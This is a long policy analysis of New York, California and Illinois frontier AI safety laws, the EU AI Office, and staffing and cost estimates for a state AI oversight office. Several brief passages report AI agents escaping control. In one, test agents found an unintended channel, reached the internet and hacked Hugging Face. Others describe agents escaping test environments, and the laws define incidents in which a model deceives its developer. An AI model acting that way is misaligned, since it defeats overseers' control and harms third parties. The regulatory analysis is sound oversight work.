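New York's RAISE Act changed a great deal between June 2025, when legislators passed it, and December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. MultiState, a government relations firm, describes the changes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores.

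| Provision | Bill in June 2025 | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Models with an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Developer may not release them | Developer must report on the risk |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones | Covered | Not covered |
| Dedicated state office, paid for by large developers | No | Yes |

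Most of these changes favor developers, though the last one does not, and the agreement also lets the state write further rules. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for outside audits.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the table shows a policy shift but not who caused it. In November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the bill, a political fund called Leading the Future said it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Hochul may also have had reasons besides industry pressure to match California, such as keeping AI companies in New York.

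The companies say they want consistent rules. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California's governor to have the state accept compliance with comparable federal or European commitments. Anthropic endorsed California's bill that September but said it would prefer federal regulation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has since endorsed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism."

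A company can sincerely support a law that also suits it. Matching state laws save developers the cost of meeting conflicting requirements and help the public compare safety reports. They also make it harder for one state to adopt stricter rules, since companies can object that that state is breaking with the standard. Support from a large developer is therefore weak evidence for or against capture.

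Illinois is evidence against strong capture, because its legislature adopted the outside audit requirement that had failed in the other two states. The requirement takes effect in 2028. Before then, somebody has to decide what auditors should test and what counts as passing, and many of the people who know how to do that work for developers.

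## AI offices in New York, California, Illinois and the European Union

The three state AI laws cover the same companies and require mostly the same documents from them. They differ in which agency receives the documents and what it can do with them. The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers, including access to the models, but it has had trouble hiring people to exercise those powers.

### What developers must file

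In the state laws, a *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large frontier developer* trains such models and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The laws deal with *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

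New York's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, is typical of the three laws. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework," a plan that explains how it decides whether a model could be dangerous and what it does if one is. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full text for five years.

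Frontier developers of any size must also report *critical safety incidents*. The New York law lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

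The first three require actual harm, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if it harmed nobody. Pipeline operators, by comparison, report leaks as well as explosions.

A recent case shows what could fall outside the definition. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), the agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such an incident injured nobody, it would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute both conditions.

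### New York

New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to carry out its law. The act puts the office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers, and has it report to the superintendent. Acting superintendent Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, described it slightly differently, as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS." Asrow also told legislators that the department had tripled its virtual currency staff since 2022 and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. DIGIT can therefore learn from colleagues who have recently built a technical unit.

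**Registration.** A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement names the developer's main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. Registration is a much weaker control than an insurer's license, because the office has no stated power to refuse it on safety grounds. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

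**Quarterly summaries.** Every three months, large developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries may be the most valuable filing, because the public cannot see what a company does with an unreleased model. But a developer can ask for a different schedule, and the law firm DWT suggests that its clients consider whether a less frequent one would suit them (DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

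**Incident reports.** Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to DIGIT needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The office must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's open-records law, but DIGIT will publish anonymized totals every year from 2028.

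DIGIT can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. For example, it could require more information after an incident, or require developers to send it their frameworks, which they now only have to post online. It could probably also set a standard format, which would make the filings much easier to compare.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not announce the office's first full-time employee until September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That background suits the office's first job, collecting the filings. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce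 RAISE Act*).

DIGIT can impose penalties only over registration and unpaid assessments. Penalties for a missing incident report, a misleading statement about risk or a breach of the developer's own framework require a lawsuit by the attorney general. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to bring these cases and started hiring for it. The unit will also handle chatbots that harm children, digital scams and intimate images made with AI, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Those areas will probably generate far more complaints than frontier models, so the unit could have little time for the RAISE Act.

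Under this division of labor, the people who read the reports cannot punish false reporting themselves. They have to notice the problem and persuade another agency to act. An advantage is that the second agency can still act if the first becomes too friendly with the companies.

Neither DIGIT nor the ASSET Unit has a laboratory. New York's best prospect for independent testing is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which the state formally launched in November 2026. It brings together more than 80 scientists to evaluate the most advanced models and develop ways to measure their safety, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are its interim directors. The center will work with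 DIGIT at the state's request. Hochul argued that too much was at stake for the state to rely on the companies' own assurances.

Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave the center $30 million, and the state university system added $25 million for research facilities, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Neither sum came from assessments on the regulated industry. The center can also use Empire AI, a $500 million computing project that New York's universities share.

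Eighty scientists would be a large team for a state regulator, but these scientists remain at their universities and will presumably keep teaching and doing other research. Access to models could be a bigger problem, because the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give anyone a model to test. The center can study released models as any customer can, but it would need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed.

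A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit the computing power that companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### California

California assigned its law, SB 53, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The office receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. The difference may matter little in practice, because a company that has already reported an incident to New York gains little by delaying its report to California.

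The larger difference is that California's office has no broad power to write rules, as DWT points out. If the filings are vague or hard to compare, DIGIT can demand better ones, while California's office may have to ask the legislature.

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. These include a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, an idea from a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In the same order, he told officials to speed up a new system for independent safety audits, according to StateScoop. In November, the governor's office released its next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*,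 2026).

Staffing is harder to judge in California and Illinois than in New York because those two states gave the work to large emergency agencies. An agency's total headcount is a poor guide to how many of its staff can understand a report on a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers it in consultation with the attorney general, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalties and 72-hour deadline match New York's, and developers again pay for administration through assessments. Registration starts in January 2027, but developers do not need to publish frameworks until 2028.

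Illinois also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an article from the law firm Skadden, describes the process. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and follow accepted auditing standards. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The audit report must explain each failure and recommend improvements. The developer must send the report to the agency and the attorney general, and publish a redacted version, within 30 days of receiving it.

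This gives Illinois something close to an examination without the state employing examiners. An auditor can compare what a company promised in its framework with what its staff did, which nobody can do from published documents. But a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The law does not require the auditor to measure how dangerous a model is.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat. Illinois has rules against conflicts of interest, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but Gujarat also had strict rules on paper. Illinois has nothing like the random assignment and repeat measurements that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. Publishing the reports may help a little, since researchers and journalists can compare them with what they know about the company. It would help more if there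 were few redactions.

Illinois's whistleblower protections could partly make up for this. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to employees who report a concern, and summarize the concerns for directors every quarter. Employees can also call a hotline at the attorney general's office. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, though its attorney general has opened a portal for tech workers.

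### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must get an independent audit of the tool for bias every year, publish a summary and notify the applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's 311 information line about automated hiring tools, three quarters of their calls went to the wrong place.

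The 17 cases were only potential violations, and some employers may have had an explanation, but a few difficult judgments can't account for a gap this large. Applicants are also unlikely to complain, because they may never learn that an algorithm was involved in rejecting them. Medical boards have the same weakness in overseeing unnecessary surgery.

Illinois will find it easier than New York City to tell whose audit is missing, because it will deal with a handful of very large companies that must register. The city has no list of employers that use hiring algorithms. But judging the quality of an audit will be harder in Illinois, because the city's bias audits mostly compare selection rates between groups, and safety audits have no equally simple measure.

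### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Its investigative powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the office can demand information and documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Most models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

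The office can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times New York's maximum for a first violation. The office can also fine a company for refusing to give access to a model.

The office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues," in which it discusses its concerns with the company. This is sensible for a new regulator that still has much to learn, and most insurance departments also write to a company before threatening it. It is still unclear whether the office will use its stronger powers when a company resists.

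In 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That unit studies how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Together the two units had 71 employees when the new powers took effect, and the Commission expects to add about 40 positions in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office. The office accepts complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

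Filling all 40 positions would bring the two units to about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that they needed at least 200.

The EU AI Office has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. The later figure of just over 140 suggests it fell short. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office can employ only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities among the 27 member states.

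A state cannot match AI companies' pay, but it can hire faster and accept foreign applicants where the law allows. The EU office attracted researchers from Oxford and Google, but its safety unit still had no head in autumn 2025. Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

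### Government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire more quickly. It started in 2023 and had about 250 employees by August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It began with £100 million, more than twice the EU office's funding. It pays above normal civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two employees of the EU office moved there in 2025.

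The institute tests advanced models and studies their risks, but it is not a regulator. It has no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce, so it depends on companies to cooperate. Having no law to enforce may make recruiting easier, because researchers can spend their time on research instead of legal procedure. But a company that disliked earlier results could withhold a model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, likewise tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and works on standards. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for the center, according to StateScoop. That is about two thirds of the yearly budget of New York's utility commission.

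### Comparing the offices

The table sorts the offices' work by how much each has to rely on what companies tell it.

| Office | Desk review | Examination | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (DIGIT) | Published frameworks, incident reports, quarterly risk summaries | No power in the act | No power in the act; the Binghamton center plans to test models |
| California (Office of Emergency Services) | Incident reports and risk summaries | No power in the act | No power in the act |
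| Illinois (emergency management agency) | Incident reports and, from 2028, audit reports | By an auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | Not required |
| EU AI Office | Documents from providers | Can demand information and documents | Can demand access to models |
| UK AI Security Institute | No legal power | No legal power | With companies' cooperation |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No legal power | No legal power | With companies' cooperation |

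The state offices therefore mostly do desk reviews. An attorney general can use ordinary investigative powers to demand records, but only after suspecting a violation. Insurance examiners, by contrast, visit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

The most important tool that AI offices lack is an agreed ratio that triggers action. No AI law has an equivalent of the capital ratio that can oblige a commissioner to take over an insurer. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations determines which developers the state laws cover, but crossing it does not mean that a model is dangerous. Developers define danger levels themselves in their frameworks. If one company treated a model as high-risk when it could help a novice make a pathogen, and another only when it could help an expert, an analyst could not rank the two companies from their reports.

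A useful ratio would need a measurement that different testers can repeat, evidence connecting it to actual harm, and a law that sets the consequences at each level. Insurance regulators could learn from decades of failed companies, but AI regulators have had no catastrophe of the kind their laws describe, so any threshold would rest heavily on expert judgment. Even a crude limit could still be worth having, because a limit that everyone knows in advance is harder to dispute than an official's opinion, especially when a company is about to release its most profitable product.

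Several other tools are missing at the state level:

- **A standard form.** Developers decide how to present their frameworks and risk assessments, so a computer cannot screen them as it does insurers' annual statements.
- **A hearing before the decision.** Unlike a utility that wants a higher rate, an AI developer does not have to prove its case to a state before it releases a model.
- **A public advocate.** No office has the legal right to see a developer's confidential evidence and argue the public's side, as consumer advocates do in rate cases.
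- **Reviewers chosen by the state.** Florida picks the experts who inspect hurricane models, but Illinois lets developers pick their auditors.

New York could create a standard form through its existing rulemaking power. The other changes would probably need new legislation.

### Sharing reports among states

Insurance departments can divide their work because they share filings and trust each other's examinations. The AI offices have no organization like the NAIC, so each could end up reading similar reports about the same companies.

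Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The states would not have to pay to build their own, and DIGIT is part of a financial regulator. The RAISE Act also seems to permit this sharing, since it lets DIGIT pass incident reports and summaries of internal risks to other government bodies after considering factors such as the severity of the incident, trade secrets and national security.

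Sharing incident reports would let states that have no AI law learn about incidents that affect their residents. It would also let the three states compare what a developer told each of them. A small staff can find discrepancies between two reports about the same incident.

Confidentiality could be an obstacle to sharing reports with other states. New York's act exempts shared reports from New York's open-records law, but another state's law may not. Developers may also write vaguer risk summaries if they expect dozens of agencies to receive them. To limit that risk, DIGIT could share incident reports widely but share the quarterly summaries only with states that can keep them confidential.

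Even if all reports are shared, someone has to analyze them. In insurance, a lead state does this for each group of companies. California would be a natural choice for AI because several leading developers have their headquarters there, but its office has less power to demand information than New York's. Many states have little capacity to help. StateScoop reported that 75 percent of state technology officials in a November 2026 survey called insufficient staffing a major challenge for their AI work. The survey mainly covered state governments' own use of AI, so the shortage of people who could assess a frontier model is probably worse.

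### Federal preemption

The federal government may try to override, or *preempt*, these laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or get Congress to act, although some news reports describe the order as a ban on state enforcement. DWT considers the New York and California laws possible "prime targets" for a challenge.

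The White House has since published a policy framework that also calls for preempting state laws, including those that regulate AI development. The Great American AI Act would preempt state laws too. It was still a discussion draft in November 2026, and a coalition of state lawmakers had urged Congress to reject it.

The administration mainly argues that companies cannot work efficiently under "a patchwork of conflicting state laws," as a White House official told Spangler. This argument is weaker for the frontier laws than for state AI laws in general, because New York, California and Illinois copied most of their definitions from one another. Their deadlines and audit rules still differ, and a second RAISE Act would increase those differences. Supporters of the state laws reply that the federal government has no equivalent protections in place, and Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication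 of responsibility."

The state laws let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as at least roughly as strict. In New York, the developer must also send the state copies of its federal reports. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, according to DWT.

The threat of preemption could make hiring harder until the dispute is settled. Assessments under the RAISE Act fund DIGIT, so a court or Congress could remove its budget along with its powers. An engineer considering a large pay cut to work there also has to consider whether the office will exist in two years.

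## How many people a state AI oversight office would need

An office that oversees a handful of AI developers has much less paperwork to read than an insurance department. But the developers' reports cover subjects as different as hacking, biological weapons and trade secrets, and one employee is unlikely to understand them all. An estimate of staff size based on the office's workload will therefore be lower than one based on the skills it needs.

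### Counting the work

An agency that wants more employees usually has to tell the legislature what they would do. The standard calculation is

*staff needed = (tasks per year × hours per task) / productive hours per person*

Colorado's Office of Information Technology used this method in March 2026, when it asked for staff to carry out the state's 2024 AI law. The office reviews proposed uses of generative AI in state government. It had handled about 150 requests and expected 500 a year, according to Citizen Portal's *OIT asks for 3.5 FTE to meet SB 24-205 obligations* (2026), an AI-written summary of the legislative meeting. The office assumed that three quarters of the reviews would take six hours and the rest 12, for an average of 7.5. At 500 reviews a year, that comes to 3,750 hours, which the office converted into 2.5 FTE. It asked for one more FTE for yearly decisions about high-risk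 systems, notices and appeals.

The calculation implies 1,500 productive hours per person. A full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year, and leave, training and meetings can easily use up the other 580.

The hours per task are the least reliable part of such an estimate. An official told the legislators that Microsoft's coding assistant may be low-risk alone but high-risk when it works on student data, so the office cannot tell from a product's name how long its review will take. If half of the reviews took 12 hours, rather than a quarter of them, the office would need three people instead of 2.5.

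Agencies and legislatures can also disagree about how many tasks there will be. A 2025 bill would have added two members to Colorado's three-member utility commission. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1126 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that this would take six FTE, made up of the two commissioners and four support staff. The commission wanted 6.5 support staff because it expected more commissioners to create more work for the staff who take part in its cases. The legislature's analysts assumed that the number of cases would stay the same. The bill died in committee, so neither assumption was tested.

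### At least two of each expert

It is safer for an office to have at least two people in each specialism, even when the formula gives fewer. Suppose an office needs 800 hours a year from someone who understands biological weapons. The formula gives about half a full-time position. But a half-time expert is often away, and nobody else in the office can check that person's judgment.

A second expert in each field is especially valuable because people resign. Suppose each expert has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year, and finding a replacement takes six months. Each post is then empty about 10 percent of the time. An office with one expert in each of five fields would have at least one field uncovered about 41 percent of the time. With two experts in each field, that falls to about 5 percent if they leave independently. The real figure would be higher, because a developer could hire both.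 A second expert also helps when the first has just left a developer and should not review that company's reports.

Incidents can happen at any hour, and keeping one person at a desk around the clock all year takes 8,760 hours, or almost six employees. New York gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, so specialists could take turns being on call instead. Six specialists would each be on call every sixth week, but if there were only two, each would be on call every other week and would probably not stay in the job long.

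The office also needs lawyers to write rules, decide which parts of a report are trade secrets, and preserve evidence that the attorney general can use. This is true even in New York, where a separate unit under the attorney general brings the lawsuits.

Research on electricity regulators supports the idea that a regulator needs a minimum number of staff. Domah, Pollitt and Stern (2002), in *Modelling the Costs of Electricity Regulation*, collected staff figures for 60 regulators worldwide, including several US state commissions. They modeled staff numbers as a function of the electricity system's size and complexity, the economy and the regulatory environment. Among developed countries, regulators with twice as many electricity customers in their territory had about 39 percent more staff, other things being equal. A small regulator therefore has many more staff per customer than a large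 one.

*Human Resource Constraints for Electricity Regulation in Developing Countries* (Pollitt and Stern, 2009) used the same equations to predict the staff of a typical regulator. The prediction was 53 people in a developed country, about 35 of them professionals, and 30 to 35 people in a developing country, 15 to 20 of them professionals. The typical developing country had a third as many customers but needed roughly 60 percent as many staff. One of the researchers had advised a small African country on telecommunications regulation. His team learned at the start that it could not recommend hiring 25 accountants, because that would be half the accountants in the country.

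Some regulators manage with fewer people. Uganda's had 18 and Namibia's 15 to 18. But a very small staff can leave a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. A 2003 study of India's state electricity commissions, cited by Pollitt and Stern, found that eight of the 12 that reported had no permanent professional or technical staff. Many of the commissions' professionals were on loan from the utility being regulated.

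These figures are only a rough guide to how many people a regulator needs, because the survey counted the staff regulators had. Regulators also defined "professional" differently. Cambodia reported 95 professionals, more than Spain's 90. Pollitt and Stern strongly suspected that staff numbers affect performance but could not test this, because they had only one year of staff data for each regulator. Law and Hansen had several years of data on medical boards and found that staff numbers had only a weak effect on discipline.

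### The hours for three kinds of office

Suppose eight companies qualify as large frontier developers, and a state is choosing among three sizes of office. The smallest does only desk review, which is roughly what New York's law provides for. The middle one also examines the companies, and the largest does both and tests the companies' models. New York would need new legislation to create either of the two larger offices.

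The table lists a year's work. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Task | Number per year | Staff hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Desk review** | | | |
| Developer's safety framework | 8 | 80 | 640 |
| Report on a new model | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Quarterly summary of internal risks | 32 | 30 | 960 |
| Incident report | 50 | 24 | 1,200 |
| Report from the public | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Registration and assessment | 8 | 25 | 200 |
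| Rules, annual report, work with other states | – | – | 1,500 |
| **Examination** | | | |
| Full examination | 8 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Follow-up on the findings | 8 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Short examination after an incident | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Legal dispute | 2 | 750 | 1,500 |
| **Testing** | | | |
| Test of a major model | 16 | 1,500 | 24,000 |
| Building and updating the tests | – | – | 9,000 |

At eighty hours per framework, an analyst has two weeks to read it, compare it with last year's and with other companies', and send questions. The estimate of fifty incident reports may be far too high under New York's narrow definition of an incident, but the state could widen that definition.

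Insurance departments spend an average of about half a person-year of their own staff's time on each examination. This estimate allows twice that, 1,500 hours, because a frontier developer is a large company and its examiners would have few precedents. It also assumes that each developer is examined every year instead of every five years, since a five-year-old finding about an AI company would be nearly useless.

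The testing figure is the least certain. Florida's experts spend perhaps 240 hours on their visit to a hurricane modeler, but they mostly check work the company has already done. A team that tests an AI model has to run its own experiments, and testing whether the model helps people with laboratory work may require human volunteers. But a state could buy or borrow tests from other institutions, which would save much of the 9,000 hours.

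Desk review comes to 6,700 hours, or about 4.5 people. Adding examinations brings the total to 24,200 hours, or 16 people, and adding tests brings it to 57,200 hours, or 38 people. These figures exclude managers.

### Posts and yearly costs

For each specialism, the office divides the hours of work by 1,500 and rounds up to get the number of staff, with a minimum of two. The split of hours between specialisms, shown in parentheses, and the numbers of managers and support staff are also assumptions.

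| Posts (hours) | Desk review | Plus examinations | Plus testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model specialists | 2 (2,400) | 5 (6,900) | 13 (18,900) |
| Cybersecurity specialists | 2 (1,200) | 4 (4,700) | 9 (12,200) |
| Biological and chemical specialists | 2 (800) | 2 (1,800) | 5 (6,300) |
| Test engineers | 0 | 0 | 5 (7,500) |
| Examiners of internal controls | 0 | 4 (5,500) | 4 (5,500) |
| Lawyers | 2 (1,000) | 2 (3,000) | 3 (3,500) |
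| Case officers | 2 (1,300) | 2 (2,300) | 3 (3,300) |
| Managers and support staff | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total posts** | **12** | **23** | **49** |

Case officers register companies, sort incoming reports and chase missing ones. Without them, expensive engineers end up doing this work. The EU's AI Office is recruiting for similar work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 enforcement jobs for 2027, and the tasks it lists for "operations specialists" include flagging inconsistencies and missed deadlines.

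The Commission's notice also suggests that 12 posts may be too few. It lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in computing hardware, auditing and forecasting. Hiring two of each would mean 20 technical staff, not counting lawyers. But under the notice one candidate can fit more than one description, and a state office that only reads reports could probably do without a hardware expert.

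For the cost of an ordinary post, the Colorado fiscal note is a useful guide. It put the six new positions at $985,702 a year, or about $164,000 each, including equipment, insurance and office space. That average covers analysts, an administrator and two commissioners with salaries of $169,776. The next table rounds it to $165,000 and makes four more assumptions:

- A technical post costs $300,000, which would probably require an exemption from normal state pay scales.
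- Outside experts charge $250 an hour. The office buys 1,000 hours a year for desk review and another 1,000 for each full examination.
- Each model test costs $150,000 for outside experts and $300,000 for computing.
- Secure computer systems cost $200,000 a year for desk review and $500,000 for either of the larger offices.

| Yearly cost, $ million | Desk review | Plus examinations | Plus testing |
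|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2.79 | 5.28 | 12.41 |
| Outside experts | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.65 |
| Computing | 0.20 | 0.50 | 5.30 |
| **Total** | **3.24** | **8.03** | **22.36** |

Even the most expensive office would cost about 15 percent as much as New York's utility commission. If eight developers split the office's budget equally, each would pay $2.8 million, or 0.56 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. For the desk review office, each would pay about $400,000.

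### If an assumption is too low

The next table doubles one assumption at a time. Doubling the hours also doubles outside experts' hours and fees, but computing stays the same.

| Assumption doubled | Desk review | Plus examinations | Plus testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 posts, $3.2m | 23 posts, $8.0m | 49 posts, $22.4m |
| Hours for every task | 14 posts, $4.1m | 40 posts, $14.3m | 87 posts, $37.3m |
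| Minimum per specialism, from two to four | 22 posts, $5.7m | 29 posts, $9.3m | 51 posts, $22.7m |
| Cost of a technical post, to $600,000 | 12 posts, $5.0m | 23 posts, $11.3m | 49 posts, $32.0m |
| Computing | 12 posts, $3.4m | 23 posts, $8.5m | 49 posts, $27.7m |

Doubling the desk review office's workload adds only two posts, because most of its specialists have time to spare. Its size depends mainly on how many fields it has to cover and the minimum number of people in each. Raising that minimum would hardly change the size of the testing office, which already has more than four people in most technical fields, but an error in the estimated hours per test could mean dozens of extra posts.

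Having 16 developers instead of eight would have nearly the same effect as doubling the hours, since most tasks come from individual companies. A state could respond by testing fewer models, since the 16 tests a year are its choice, but it can't control how many incident reports arrive.

### Published proposals

The published proposals for the EU are much larger. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 for the AI Office's safety and compliance units. He argued in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) that the units would need experts on every serious risk, on the market and on the law, and would have to move as fast as the technology.

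Voss's number is based more on comparisons with other teams than on a count of tasks. The UK's institute had over 150 staff at the time, and the Commission had promised 200 to enforce its law on large online platforms. Such comparisons can persuade a parliament, but they don't show whether those teams were the right size.

The EU also has more to do than a state would. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, Transformer reported. If each company required as many hours of work as in the testing office, 27 companies would need about 112 people, not counting managers, which is not far from Pour Demain's figure. That probably overstates the work, because many of the 27 do not train the most advanced models. But the EU office also writes guidelines, works with 27 member states and has well over 100 responsibilities.

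The EU's actual team is much closer in size to the state testing office, which would have 32 technical staff. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people just before its powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It is still unknown whether 36 people are enough, since the unit has had its powers for only four months.

### Pay and recruitment

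A state that budgets for 32 technical posts may not be able to fill them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* calls talent the "number one bottleneck" for an institution like the AI Office. Even at $300,000 per post for salary, benefits and office costs, a state would pay far less than leading AI companies can.

The UK institute recruited senior people from DeepMind and OpenAI anyway. Besides paying more, it was free from normal bureaucracy, which its chair, Ian Hogarth, said let it act like "great startups within government." A state can copy that freedom cheaply by letting the office make job offers in weeks instead of months.

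New graduates could fill some posts, checking filings and helping run tests, though they would be less convincing than leading researchers in discussions with a developer's chief scientist. Govern For America's *AI x Talent* (2025), based partly on interviews with officials in 13 states, found that more young technical people wanted to work in government than the states were hiring. It attributed this to poor matchmaking and proposed university partnerships and donor-funded fellowships. Govern For America runs a fellowship for recent graduates, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

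Another source of staff is former federal employees. Siegel Singh (2026), in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons*, argues that federal layoffs have given states an unusual chance to hire technologists. Federal technology teams had spent less than half as much as private companies do to recruit such people.

Utility commissions have faced a similar problem with cybersecurity and extreme weather. O'Quinn advises them to list their tasks and then the skills each task requires, and offers sample job descriptions. An AI office that did the same might find that it needs someone who can audit access to a company's servers more than it needs another machine learning researcher.

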